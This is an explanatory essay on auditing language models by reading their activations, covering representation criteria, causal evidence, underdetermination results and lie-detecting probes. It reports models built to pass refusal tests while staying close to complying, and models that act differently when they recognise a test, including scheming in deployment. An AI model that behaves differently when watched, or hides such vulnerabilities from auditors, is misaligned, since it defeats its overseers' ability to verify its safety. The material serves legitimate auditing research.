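# Auditing the Internal Representations of Language Models Against Their Behaviour

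## What an internal variable is and what it means to audit one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, appends it to the passage and runs the network again. The network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to these probabilities. Researchers often claim that some quantity in the activations tracks something meaningful, such as whether a statement is true or whether the prompt is a test. An internal variable is a quantity computed from a model's activations that someone claims represents a particular thing and plays a particular role in producing the model's outputs.

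A behavioural audit examines only a model's inputs and outputs, while a representation audit reads or changes the model's activations to test a claim about an internal variable. A developer might use such a claim to build an alarm that goes off when a model asserts a statement that its activations mark as false. The alarm would be reliable only if the activations do mark falsehood.

### From text to activations

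Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the parts of a transformer. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words). A lookup table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. From there on, the network carries one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position.

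The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer holds an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each of these takes the residual stream as its input, computes an update and adds the update back. If hₗ stands for the residual stream after layer l, then

h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

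The attention module moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others by taking dot products, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The update at a position is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. The MLP treats every position separately. It maps the vector into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and maps the result back. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities.

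In models that generate text, the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones, which limits where a variable can be. When the network processes "Paris" in "Paris is in France", nothing at that position can depend on whether the sentence turns out true, because the position has no access to the rest of the sentence. A variable for the truth of the sentence has to be at its last word or later.

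### Why a direction or a set of components can be a variable

Every module adds its output to the stream, so the activation at layer l is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all attention modules and MLPs up to that layer. An experimenter can therefore isolate, delete or replace one module's output. Later modules first multiply this sum by matrices, which amounts to measuring how far it extends along certain directions. This suggests that a direction in activation space might carry a piece of information. If v is a unit vector in that direction, the variable's value for an activation h is the scalar projection v·h.

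The individual numbers in the vector may not be meaningful on their own. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so a meaningful direction may lie at any angle to them. In the MLPs, each neuron is a distinct unit of computation, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. If so, a reading along one direction will usually pick up a little of others.

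The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions are the units of representation. Its strong form covers all concepts, and its weak form only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and many counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Anyone who proposes a direction for a property is therefore also guessing that the property is one-dimensional. It might instead occupy a plane or a larger subspace, in which case two researchers with different datasets could find different directions that each capture only part of it.

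A researcher can also propose a circuit, which is a set of model components (such as particular attention heads and MLPs) claimed to carry out a particular task. The candidate variable is then what those components jointly add to the stream. For instance, in a sentence where one of two names has already appeared twice, a group of heads might supply the name that should come next.

### The parts of a claim

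The claim "this direction represents whether a statement is true" is vague about where the variable is, what it supposedly represents, and what it supposedly does. A testable version would specify all three. It might be that in layer 15, at the full stop ending an English factual statement, the projection onto the direction v is high when the statement is true and low when it is false, and that later layers depend on this number when the model answers whether the statement is correct. Layer 15 is an invented example, but a real claim needs to specify a layer.

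Each part raises a question: can the property be read at that place, does the model use it, and is the label right? The label "true" is right if it describes what the variable tracks better than a closely related label would. A direction that separates true from false statements might instead track whether most people would agree with a statement, whether it sounds like an encyclopaedia, or whether the model is about to answer "yes". Any of these would also separate true from false statements accurately on an ordinary set of facts, and could well affect the output.

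Machine learning researchers have not always used so strict a standard. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, repeats the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that they call nearly any causal step between a network's input and its output a representation. If the term is used that loosely, calling a direction a representation of truth would mean only that the direction has some effect.

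### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter standard, with three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property while a model performs some task. The activations must bear information about the property, the model must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property.

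Harding tests for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from activations. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Z | h) is what remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss (its average penalty for putting low probability on the correct label) can never fall below H(Z | h). A low loss therefore guarantees a minimum of information. With equal numbers of true and false statements, H(Z) is one bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations hold at least 0.7 bits about truth. The guarantee runs one way only: a poor probe may simply have been the wrong probe.

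It is harder to show that the model uses the information. Harding proposes reducing the information that an activation carries about the property, leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding substitutes probes for them, using all the successful probes that are plausible given the architecture of those layers. If the property is truth, an intervention counts as removing the information only if every one of these probes becomes less certain about truth, and it counts as leaving the activation otherwise unchanged only if probes for every other property still make nearly the same predictions.

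Harding illustrates the need for the second condition with BERT, an earlier language model that fills in blanks. Given "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT correctly assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". Suppose a researcher erases the information about singular and plural, and this difference disappears. If the edit also scrambled information about how the sentence parses, the experiment has not shown that BERT used number. Erasing a truth direction could similarly disturb information about topic, negation or grammar. Harding grants that the condition is too demanding to meet in full and that deciding which probes are plausible stand-ins remains an open problem. In practice, the strength of the evidence that a model uses a variable therefore depends on which side effects the experimenter checked for.

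The criterion of misrepresentation requires that a variable be able to represent something incorrectly. It responds to a puzzle in the philosophy of mind that Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this puzzle. Suppose a brain state represents dogs because dogs cause it, but a fox in poor light causes it too. We want to call the fox case a mistake, but if a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or fox in poor light" and is never mistaken.

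Suppose the projection onto the truth direction is high for "Bats are blind", which is false but widely believed. Either the direction represents truth and is wrong in this case, or it represents popular acceptance and is correct. Harding would shift the activation towards "false", hold everything else fixed, and see whether the model's answer improves. If it does, Harding would conclude that the original activation misrepresented the statement. This test provides information that accuracy scores cannot, but it does not rule out popular acceptance by itself, because a model that relied on popular acceptance to answer questions about truth would also improve under the same shift. Ruling it out requires checking that probes for other properties do not change, which works only for alternatives that the auditor has thought of and has the data to probe for.

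Teleosemantic theories, which began with Ruth Millikan, offer another answer to Fodor. They hold that a state's content is determined by its function, and that the function comes from evolutionary selection or a history of successful use. Language models did not evolve, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that the relevant functions need not come from biological evolution alone, so training might help determine their states' functions.

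On Yetman's own account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the printing works, but someone navigating by it does nothing that depends on the information about the ink, so the map does not represent the ink. Using the map to soak up spilled milk would not count as exploiting its information, since that use has nothing to do with the map's content.

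Robust behaviour has to survive small changes in circumstances, so a truth direction that matters only for one phrasing of the question would not qualify. But the behaviour need not be successful. Yetman notes that a person who consistently reads a map upside down gets lost consistently but still has a map. Similarly, a model instructed to lie might depend on a truth variable to say false things. Harding's definitions can cover this case because they score the output against whatever task the experimenter chooses, but the experimenter then has to choose the task carefully.

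### The causal ladder

Harding and Yetman ask what a representation is. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) addresses how much a given experiment can show, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl ranks questions on a ladder of three rungs: association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above. Joshi and colleagues work mainly with a model's refusals of harmful requests, but the scheme also applies to truth.

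Suppose a probe on layer 15's activations predicts with high accuracy whether statements are true. This association shows that truth is decodable from layer 15 on statements like those tested, but not that the model represents truth there, let alone that the layer computes it. Something computed in an earlier layer, such as how familiar the statement is, could be shaping both the layer's activations and the model's answers.

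Suppose a researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations and the model calls more statements true. In Pearl's notation, the experiment compares p(y) with p(y | do(h := h + αv)), where y is the output, α is the size of the push and "do" marks a change the experimenter imposes. The researcher may then claim that pushing along this direction at this layer changes the model's answers on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. The direction may still mix several concepts, other directions may work as well, and the push may work through a route the model does not ordinarily use. The experiment also shows only that the push is sufficient to change the answer, not that the model needs the direction to reach its usual answers.

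A counterfactual claim concerns only a single run. For example, after a model says that bats are blind, we might claim that it would have said otherwise if the projection had been low. Pearl's method for evaluating such a claim has three steps: infer from the observed run the background factors that produced it, make the change, and compute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiments carry out only the second step, and that many counterfactual claims about language models are really interventional ones.

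This last point is less clear-cut than the other two. A network with fixed weights is a known function, and anyone with access can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. For claims about raw activations, that looks like enough to answer a counterfactual question. But if the claim is about truth, the experimenter must also decide what should stay the same when "the statement's truth value" changes, and the network's equations do not determine that. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when such experiments coincide with proper counterfactual reasoning. Harding's test for use is also worded as a counterfactual about a single input, whereas experimenters mostly report averages over many inputs.

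In addition to evidence from the right rung, Joshi and colleagues require identifiability, which means that the evidence must single out one answer rather than leave several that fit equally well. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately. Truth and popular acceptance are likewise inseparable in a dataset of well-known facts and obvious falsehoods. Adding more examples of the same kind would not help, but adding a few hundred popular misconceptions might. In a pilot count of 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, which suggests that published work often overlooks such limits.

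### What each kind of audit needs

To run a behavioural audit, an auditor only needs to be able to send inputs to a model and record its outputs. The evidence is a finite set of input–output pairs, from which the auditor makes claims about what the model does on those inputs and, by extrapolation, on similar ones. Barez and colleagues describe such tests as fast, cheap and easy to run at scale.

An auditor needs access to a model's activations to read a variable, and must be able to change them during a run to find out whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that outsiders often have neither kind of access to a deployed system. Such access can help an auditor explain how an output came about. A behavioural audit that gives a model a thousand statements can establish how many false ones it endorses, but it cannot easily distinguish a model that lacks the relevant information from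 one that has it and endorses the falsehood anyway, since both give the same answer. A sound truth variable could distinguish them, because in the second case its reading would be low while the model says "true".

A representation audit depends on the variable being sound, and showing this is slow. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis of internals may find one causal pathway and miss others, and that even a mechanism confirmed by experiment may not give reliable control over the behaviour. The audit also still requires measuring behaviour, because the evidence that a model uses a direction is a change in its outputs. An auditor who measures those outputs badly will be wrong about the direction too.

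## What inputs and outputs can and cannot show about internals

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*. Black-box access is all that a behavioural audit needs: inputs and outputs, without the activations. The usual argument for wanting more is that behaviour underdetermines mechanism, or in other words that networks which work differently can behave alike. Written out in full, it runs:

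1. A behavioural audit gives the auditor a set of input–output pairs and nothing more.
2. Networks with different internal mechanisms can produce the same pairs.
3. The claim under audit is true of some of these networks and false of others.
4. Nothing else the auditor knows rules out the networks of which the claim is false.

The audit therefore cannot establish the claim. The argument is valid, so an objector has to deny a premise, and how plausible that is depends on the claim. "This model refused these 500 requests" describes only the input-output pairs, so it is true of every network that produces them. "This model refused because it recognised the requests as harmful" may be true of some of those networks and false of others.

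### Finite tests

Different networks with the same outputs are easiest to find when the tests are limited. Barez and colleagues mention contaminated test sets as one difficulty, because a model that has memorised the answers may get the same score as a model that can solve the problems.

Rare conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose a model misbehaves only in a context that comes up in one test prompt out of 10,000. An auditor who runs 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if the number of tests multiplied by the chance of hitting the rare context is around one or less, some error in the estimated risk is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the auditor chooses each test in light of the earlier answers. Probing the model's internals can get around this limit if the probe works.

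Testing a model on more samples helps reveal its behaviour in rare contexts, but helps much less if the model can detect that it is being tested. More samples from a recognisable test do not show what the model does elsewhere, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

The argument would be stronger if networks could match on every test of a given kind, however many times the auditor ran it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when networks match in this way and how much evidence an experiment can provide when they do not.

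A network's mechanism, written θ, is the full set of probabilities with which its parts respond to one another. A claim has the form F(θ) > c, where F is some quantity that depends on the mechanism and c is a threshold. The experimenter chooses from a set of actions. In each action a, the experimenter sets some parts of the network, lets it run and records some parts, and the results follow a probability distribution Pₐ(θ). The experimenter runs trials until the evidence meets a rule for asserting the claim, chosen so that the probability of asserting a false claim is at most α.

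Let θ′ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. The experimenter needs the results to look different under θ and under θ′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different two distributions are:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which one trial favours P over Q when P is true. It is zero only if P and Q are identical. He and colleagues then define the information distance

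D*(θ) = max_w inf_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)),

where wₐ is the share of trials that goes to action a and "inf" is, in effect, the minimum. In words: for a given division of trials among the actions, find the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from the true one, and take the average evidence per trial against it. Then choose the division that makes this number as large as possible.

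If D* is zero, some falsifying mechanism gives the same results (or results as close as you like) whatever the experimenter does. The rule will then assert the claim with probability at most α even if it is true, no matter how many trials there are. If D* is above zero, the experimenter can certify the claim, and the expected number of trials is at least

log(1/α) / D*(θ).

Roughly, an error rate of α requires evidence that favours the true mechanism over its closest rival by a factor of 1/α, and each trial adds only D* to the logarithm of that factor. With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3, so testing a claim with D* = 0.01 takes at least 300 trials on average. He and colleagues also give a procedure whose average number of trials approaches this minimum as α shrinks, without needing to know the best division of trials in advance.

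D* can be tiny even when the claim is true by a wide margin. In one family of small networks, the measured quantity F jumps from low to high at a sharp boundary. Just above the boundary, F exceeds the threshold by 0.39 bits, but a slight change to the network would make the claim false. There, D* is 0.594h², where h is the distance to the boundary. By the formula, certifying the claim takes at least about 3,000 trials at h = 0.04 and about 13 million at h = 0.000625, although the margin hardly changes.

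### Two networks with the same outputs

He and colleagues built two four-unit networks for which D* is exactly zero under behavioural testing. Each unit is either on or off. One network is recurrent. Each of its units reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on, which the four units get right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The other network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit correctly copies the one before it with probability 0.697. In both networks, the input is the starting state of unit 1. The output is the state two steps later of unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain.

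The outputs match because noise weakens the signal by the same amount in both networks. If "on" is −1 and "off" is +1, the product of a set of units' states is −1 exactly when an odd number of them are on. A unit's next state is therefore the product of the three states it reads, times a noise term that is +1 if the unit updates correctly and −1 if it does not. After two steps, the output is a product in which unit 1's starting state appears three times and every other starting state appears twice. Any state squared is 1, so only unit 1's starting state and four noise terms remain. The noise terms have averages of 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, which multiply to 0.155. In the chain, the signal goes through two copying steps whose noise terms average 0.394 each, and 0.394² is also 0.155. In both networks, the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578, whatever the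 other units' starting states.

The networks differ in integrated information, written φ. This is roughly how much of a system's power to constrain its own past and next states disappears under the least damaging way of cutting the system into parts. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain, where nothing feeds back into the first unit. (A contested theory identifies φ with consciousness. He and colleagues use it because they can compute it exactly and behaviour does not determine it.)

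An experimenter who can only set the input and read the output at this delay cannot tell which network it is. Recording one interior unit is enough to distinguish them. After one step, unit 2 of the chain tends to match unit 1's starting state. In the recurrent network, unit 2 tends to match that state if units 3 and 4 started out alike, and to be its opposite if they did not. Even with a sensor that misreports one reading in ten, each trial adds about 0.17 to the log odds. Since the natural log of 20 is about 3, reaching odds of 20:1 takes about 17 trials. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. These figures apply only to distinguishing the recurrent network from one particular rival. Certifying that φ is above zero would require ruling out every network with φ = 0, which could take more trials.

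The two networks' outputs match after two steps, but an auditor who compared them after one step or three could tell the networks apart. However, He and colleagues prove that for any delay the auditor picks, some larger feed-forward network matches the recurrent one at that delay. Testing at a new delay may therefore rule out a particular feed-forward network, but no single delay rules out all of them.

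Reading activations does not guarantee that a representation audit will get an answer either, because internal access can leave gaps of the same kind. If one unit of a four-unit network is not recorded, one-step recordings of the others are compatible with values of φ that differ by up to 1.13 bits, when the largest possible value is 1.21. More one-step recordings would not narrow this range. When several units are hidden, an experimenter may have to set one of them directly to distinguish between possibilities that recordings of any length would leave open.

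These are toy systems, but trained networks can differ in similar ways. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the running answer with 90% reliability had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In the same preprint, they use live interventions to certify claims about circuits in language models.

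### What identical outputs do fix

In one setting, complete knowledge of behaviour does fix something about internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, start from a known theorem about the last layer of networks that include language models. Let f(x) be the last-layer vector for input x and g(y) the learned vector for token y. Softmax acts on the scores f(x)·g(y), so for any two tokens y and y₀,

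log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Now suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same dimension, gives every token the same probability on every input. Its vectors must satisfy the same equations with the same left-hand sides. Given as many suitable tokens as f has dimensions, we can solve for f(x) and find that f(x) = A f′(x), where A is an invertible matrix that does not depend on the input. (The theorem assumes that the vectors are varied enough to span the whole space, which is easy to satisfy when the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension.)

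So if a linear probe can distinguish true statements from false ones using one model's last layer, an equally good linear probe exists for the other model's last layer. The underdetermination argument fails for claims about what is linearly readable from that layer, because any such claim is true of all the matching networks or of none.

The theorem requires exactly equal probabilities on every input, which real audits do not establish. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, showed that nearly equal probabilities are not enough for the theorem's conclusion to hold. They constructed pairs of models that agree on the most likely token but arrange the vectors for the other tokens differently. As the token vectors g(y) get longer, the top token's probability approaches one and the KL divergence between the models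 goes to zero. The last-layer vectors f(x) stay fixed, and no linear map turns one model's into the other's.

Closeness in a different sense does help. The 2026 work uses logit distance, which compares the scores f(x)·g(y) before softmax, and proves that a small logit distance guarantees similar representations up to a linear map. A small KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee of a small logit distance. If τ is a lower bound on the probability that either model gives any token, then

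(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)² / τ] × KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of one millionth, the formula would allow a squared logit distance of 23.

Developers often train a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, usually by minimising KL divergence. In experiments on image models, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained on logit distance kept more of these concepts. Auditors should therefore be wary of assuming that a direction found in one model also exists in a student trained to imitate it, although nobody has shown the same loss for something like a truth direction in a language model.

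All of this concerns the last layer, but most proposed variables are in earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the approach to any layer, but the result then depends on how much the later layers stretch or compress distances between activations. An auditor could not learn this from outputs alone.

### Equal accuracy after different training

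Ordinary training can also produce networks with similar scores but different internals. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits, in the same sequence. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met Mutlu's criteria for a match, which required both networks to have at least 97% accuracy and be within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

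Mutlu compared the activations at two layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations are the same up to rotation and overall scale. The average difference, measured as one minus CKA, was 0.139 in the matched pairs (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153). In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 training updates, when the average accuracy gap was only 0.18 points. It was 0.162 when the two phases used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated in the other.

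The matched networks had similar accuracy but still disagreed on about 3% of images, so they did not compute the same function, and an auditor comparing individual answers would have noticed. The importance of the internal difference is also unclear. CKA changes under linear maps other than rotations and overall scaling, so two networks could be equivalent in the sense of the last-layer theorem and still score below 1. When Mutlu trained new linear probes on one layer, probe accuracy differed between the two training orders by 0.09 points with 500 labelled images per digit and by 0.58 points with 50. The networks seem to have arranged much the same information in different ways, which would mainly be a problem for someone who reused a direction from one network in the other without checking it.

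### The audit gap

Safety auditors may want to know how close a model is to misbehaving, as well as whether it misbehaves on their tests. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) study models that behave safely on tests but are close to misbehaving. They started with three small open-weight models that refuse harmful requests (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B) and trained a variant of each that kept refusing in ordinary use but would comply after a small change to its internal state. They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the safety that observation can certify and the vulnerability that intervention reveals.

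The variants passed the behavioural tests. They complied with 0%, 0% and 5% of direct harmful requests, compared with 0%, 2% and 13% for the originals. Their answers to harmless requests barely changed. Jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, worked more often on one variant than on its original and less often on another. Jiang and colleagues also trained a probe on each original model's activations to separate refusals from compliant answers, and each probe worked equally well on the corresponding variant.

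The models did differ under intervention. Jiang and colleagues searched for small changes to the activations at one middle layer that would make each model comply with harmful prompts. They succeeded on 54% to 86% of prompts for the variants and 3% to 48% for the originals, while random changes of the same size worked at most 12% of the time. When they fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the variants reached 80% compliance within five training steps, and the originals needed 10 to 25.

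How much this matters depends on who can access the internals. Anyone can alter a model whose weights are public, but a customer who can only send text cannot directly change a model's activations. The two models also differed in how they responded to text. On Llama, an automated search for adversarial text led to harmful answers for 13 of 25 requests on the variant and 4 of 25 on the original. Their input–output functions were therefore different, but the behavioural tests had not used the inputs that reveal the difference. The audit gap is thus an example of the limits of finite testing, rather than of networks that no behavioural test could tell apart.

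The probe's failure is also specific to where it measured activations. It used activations averaged over the model's response, but the change was clearest at the last token of the prompt. Jiang and colleagues could see the change there, but they needed to compare the model with an openly harmful version of it to know which direction in activation space to examine.

The auditor may, however, know something else that rules out the bad networks. If ordinary training hardly ever produces them, a clean record of refusals and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model would together provide real assurance. Jiang and colleagues claim that their variants prove the gap is possible, not that it is common. They ran the same audit on five released models, one of which somebody had deliberately stripped of its safety training. None of the other four showed a large gap, although Qwen2.5-7B complied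 on 16 of 60 prompts under a push along the harmful direction and on 8 of 60 under a random push. Four models are too few to establish how rare the problem is.

### Where behaviour is the better evidence

The underdetermination argument is about claims about mechanism, but many safety claims are about conduct. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) consider how an auditor should deal with models that behave differently when tested. They describe four kinds of evidence and put behaviour first, meaning a measured difference between what the model does in test-like and ordinary contexts. The others are the model's statements that it is being tested, internal representations of being tested, and experiments that remove cues one at a time to find which ones cause the difference.

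Vishwarupe and colleagues put behaviour first because a safety claim depends on what the model does, and because outsiders can measure behaviour with ordinary access to the model. Internal evidence usually requires the developer's cooperation, so a method centred on it would make independent auditors rely on the companies they audit. Vishwarupe and colleagues also point out that an internal representation of being tested is not in itself evidence that the model acts differently. A model could register that a prompt looks like a benchmark and still behave as it otherwise would have. Developers have found internal signs of test recognition in released models, but the cases Vishwarupe and colleagues reviewed lacked matched measurements of behaviour.

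The quantity they want auditors to estimate is the evaluation differential,

ED = P_T − P_D,

where P_T is the average score for some behaviour in test-like contexts and P_D is the average in contexts like deployment. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of test runs and a developer claims that the rate in deployment is below 10%. If other evidence suggests that ED is about −20 percentage points, then the deployment rate is about 25% and the claim is false, even though the test result seemed to support it.

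An average over test and deployment contexts cannot reveal ED. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in every deployment has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in each. This is another case of underdetermination, but auditors can address it with behavioural evidence by measuring the two contexts separately. Constructing a convincing deployment context is difficult, and if the auditor cannot do so, Vishwarupe and colleagues would classify the claim as undetermined. If the model can tell the constructed context from real use, the auditor may measure a difference near zero when the true one is large.

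Sufficiently demanding behaviour can also be evidence about internals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to generalise to multi-step, goal-directed tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's choices. Better performance or more complex goals require a more accurate model. Behaviour can therefore refute the claim that such an agent has no information about how its environment works. However, the proof does not show which layer or direction an auditor would need to read to find that information.

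### Beliefs inferred from answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer something like an internal variable from outputs alone. They asked nine language models about 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment gave the higher average result. Each model answered 16 prompts per case. Three asked in different ways how likely the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision that should depend on that likelihood. Some decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, acting only if the probability is above a third is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accepting a bet at 2:1 odds.

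Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no decision j, they fit

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) = log[z/(1 − z)]. The condition on βⱼ means that a higher z always makes the action more likely. They also assume that the answers are independent of each other once z is known, and they anchor z to the probability that the model states. These restrictions are essential, because with no limits on the formula a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

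They then took new cases, inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving z a second dimension made no detectable difference. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Less capable models were harder to predict and more sensitive to wording. They often required more confidence before acting when the choice was presented as a bet.

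This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful description of how the stronger models answer such questions. But unlike a direction in activations, z has no location in the network, and nobody can change it during a run to see whether the answers change. The model may have one quantity that feeds all 16 answers, or several that usually agree. z also cannot conflict with the answers, because it is a summary of them. If a model consistently pretended to think that a patient was healthy, z would be low. An auditor looking for dishonesty wants a variable that could be high in that situation.

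Some philosophers hold an interpretationist view, on which a system has a belief if attributing that belief to it, along with suitable desires and rationality, predicts its actions well enough. Networks that behave alike would then have the same beliefs, so the underdetermination argument would not apply to claims about belief. Smolin and Wilder do not take a side on whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state.

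Behavioural results do suggest what researchers should look for inside a model. Suppose someone proposes that a direction in the activations represents a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease. The projection onto that direction should rise with z from patient to patient, and pushing the activations along it should shift all 16 answers together, in roughly the proportions that the fitted curves predict. If the push changed the stated probability but not the decisions, "belief" would be too broad a label. Researchers would also have to take the activations from the same run as the answers, because when Smolin and Wilder let two of the models reason before answering, about half of the variation in the probability a model gave for a case depended on which line of reasoning it happened to produce.

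## Reading a variable with a probe

The number that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's answers has no location in the network. Researchers who want a variable with a location usually start by training a probe. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction, which is the proposed variable.

### Building a linear probe

Suppose an auditor wants a variable for whether a model's reply is a lie. The auditor first collects labelled examples, perhaps 1,000 honest replies and 1,000 replies in which the model gave a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. The next step is to run each conversation through the model and save the residual stream at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the reply. Each conversation becomes a vector h with a label y, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply. The probe turns h into a probability:

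p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The loss on one example is −log p for a lie and −log(1 − p) for an honest reply. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss and leaves the language model unchanged.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose w = (0.8, −0.6) and b = −0.5. A lie with activations (2, −1) gets a score of 1.6 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.7, so p is 0.85. An honest reply with activations (0.5, 1.5) gets a score of 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.0, so p is 0.27, which is correctly below one half but could be lower. One fitting step on this reply, with a step size of 1, subtracts 0.27 × h from w and 0.27 from b, which lowers p to 0.13. Fitting repeats such steps over all the examples until the loss stops falling.

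The auditor then tests the probe on examples it was not trained on. Examples held back from the original 2,000 make a weak test, because they share prompts and topics with the rest. A better test uses examples from another source, such as conversations in which the model plays a salesperson with a reason to lie. An auditor who tries many layers should also use separate data to choose between them, since the best of 60 layers on the test set will score well partly by luck.

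Most papers report the AUROC (or AUC), which is the probability that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest replies above lies. Using the probe to flag lies also requires a threshold. Recall is the share of lies that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest replies that do. The false-positive rate matters most when lies are rare. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 90 of the 100 lies in 100,000 replies, but would also flag 999 honest replies.

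### What a high score leaves open

A high score on new data shows that a classifier can recover the property from the activations. This is evidence of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, and it is easier to get than one might expect. A model computes its activations from text, so for a given model they cannot contain information about the label that the text lacks, but they may preserve most of what the text contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. The probe may therefore be computing the property itself rather than reading it from the model.

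The probe may also have found a different property that correlates with the label. If every lie in the training data came from a prompt telling the model to lie, the probe could succeed by detecting that instruction. Even if the probe has found the intended variable, later layers might not use it.

### Control tasks

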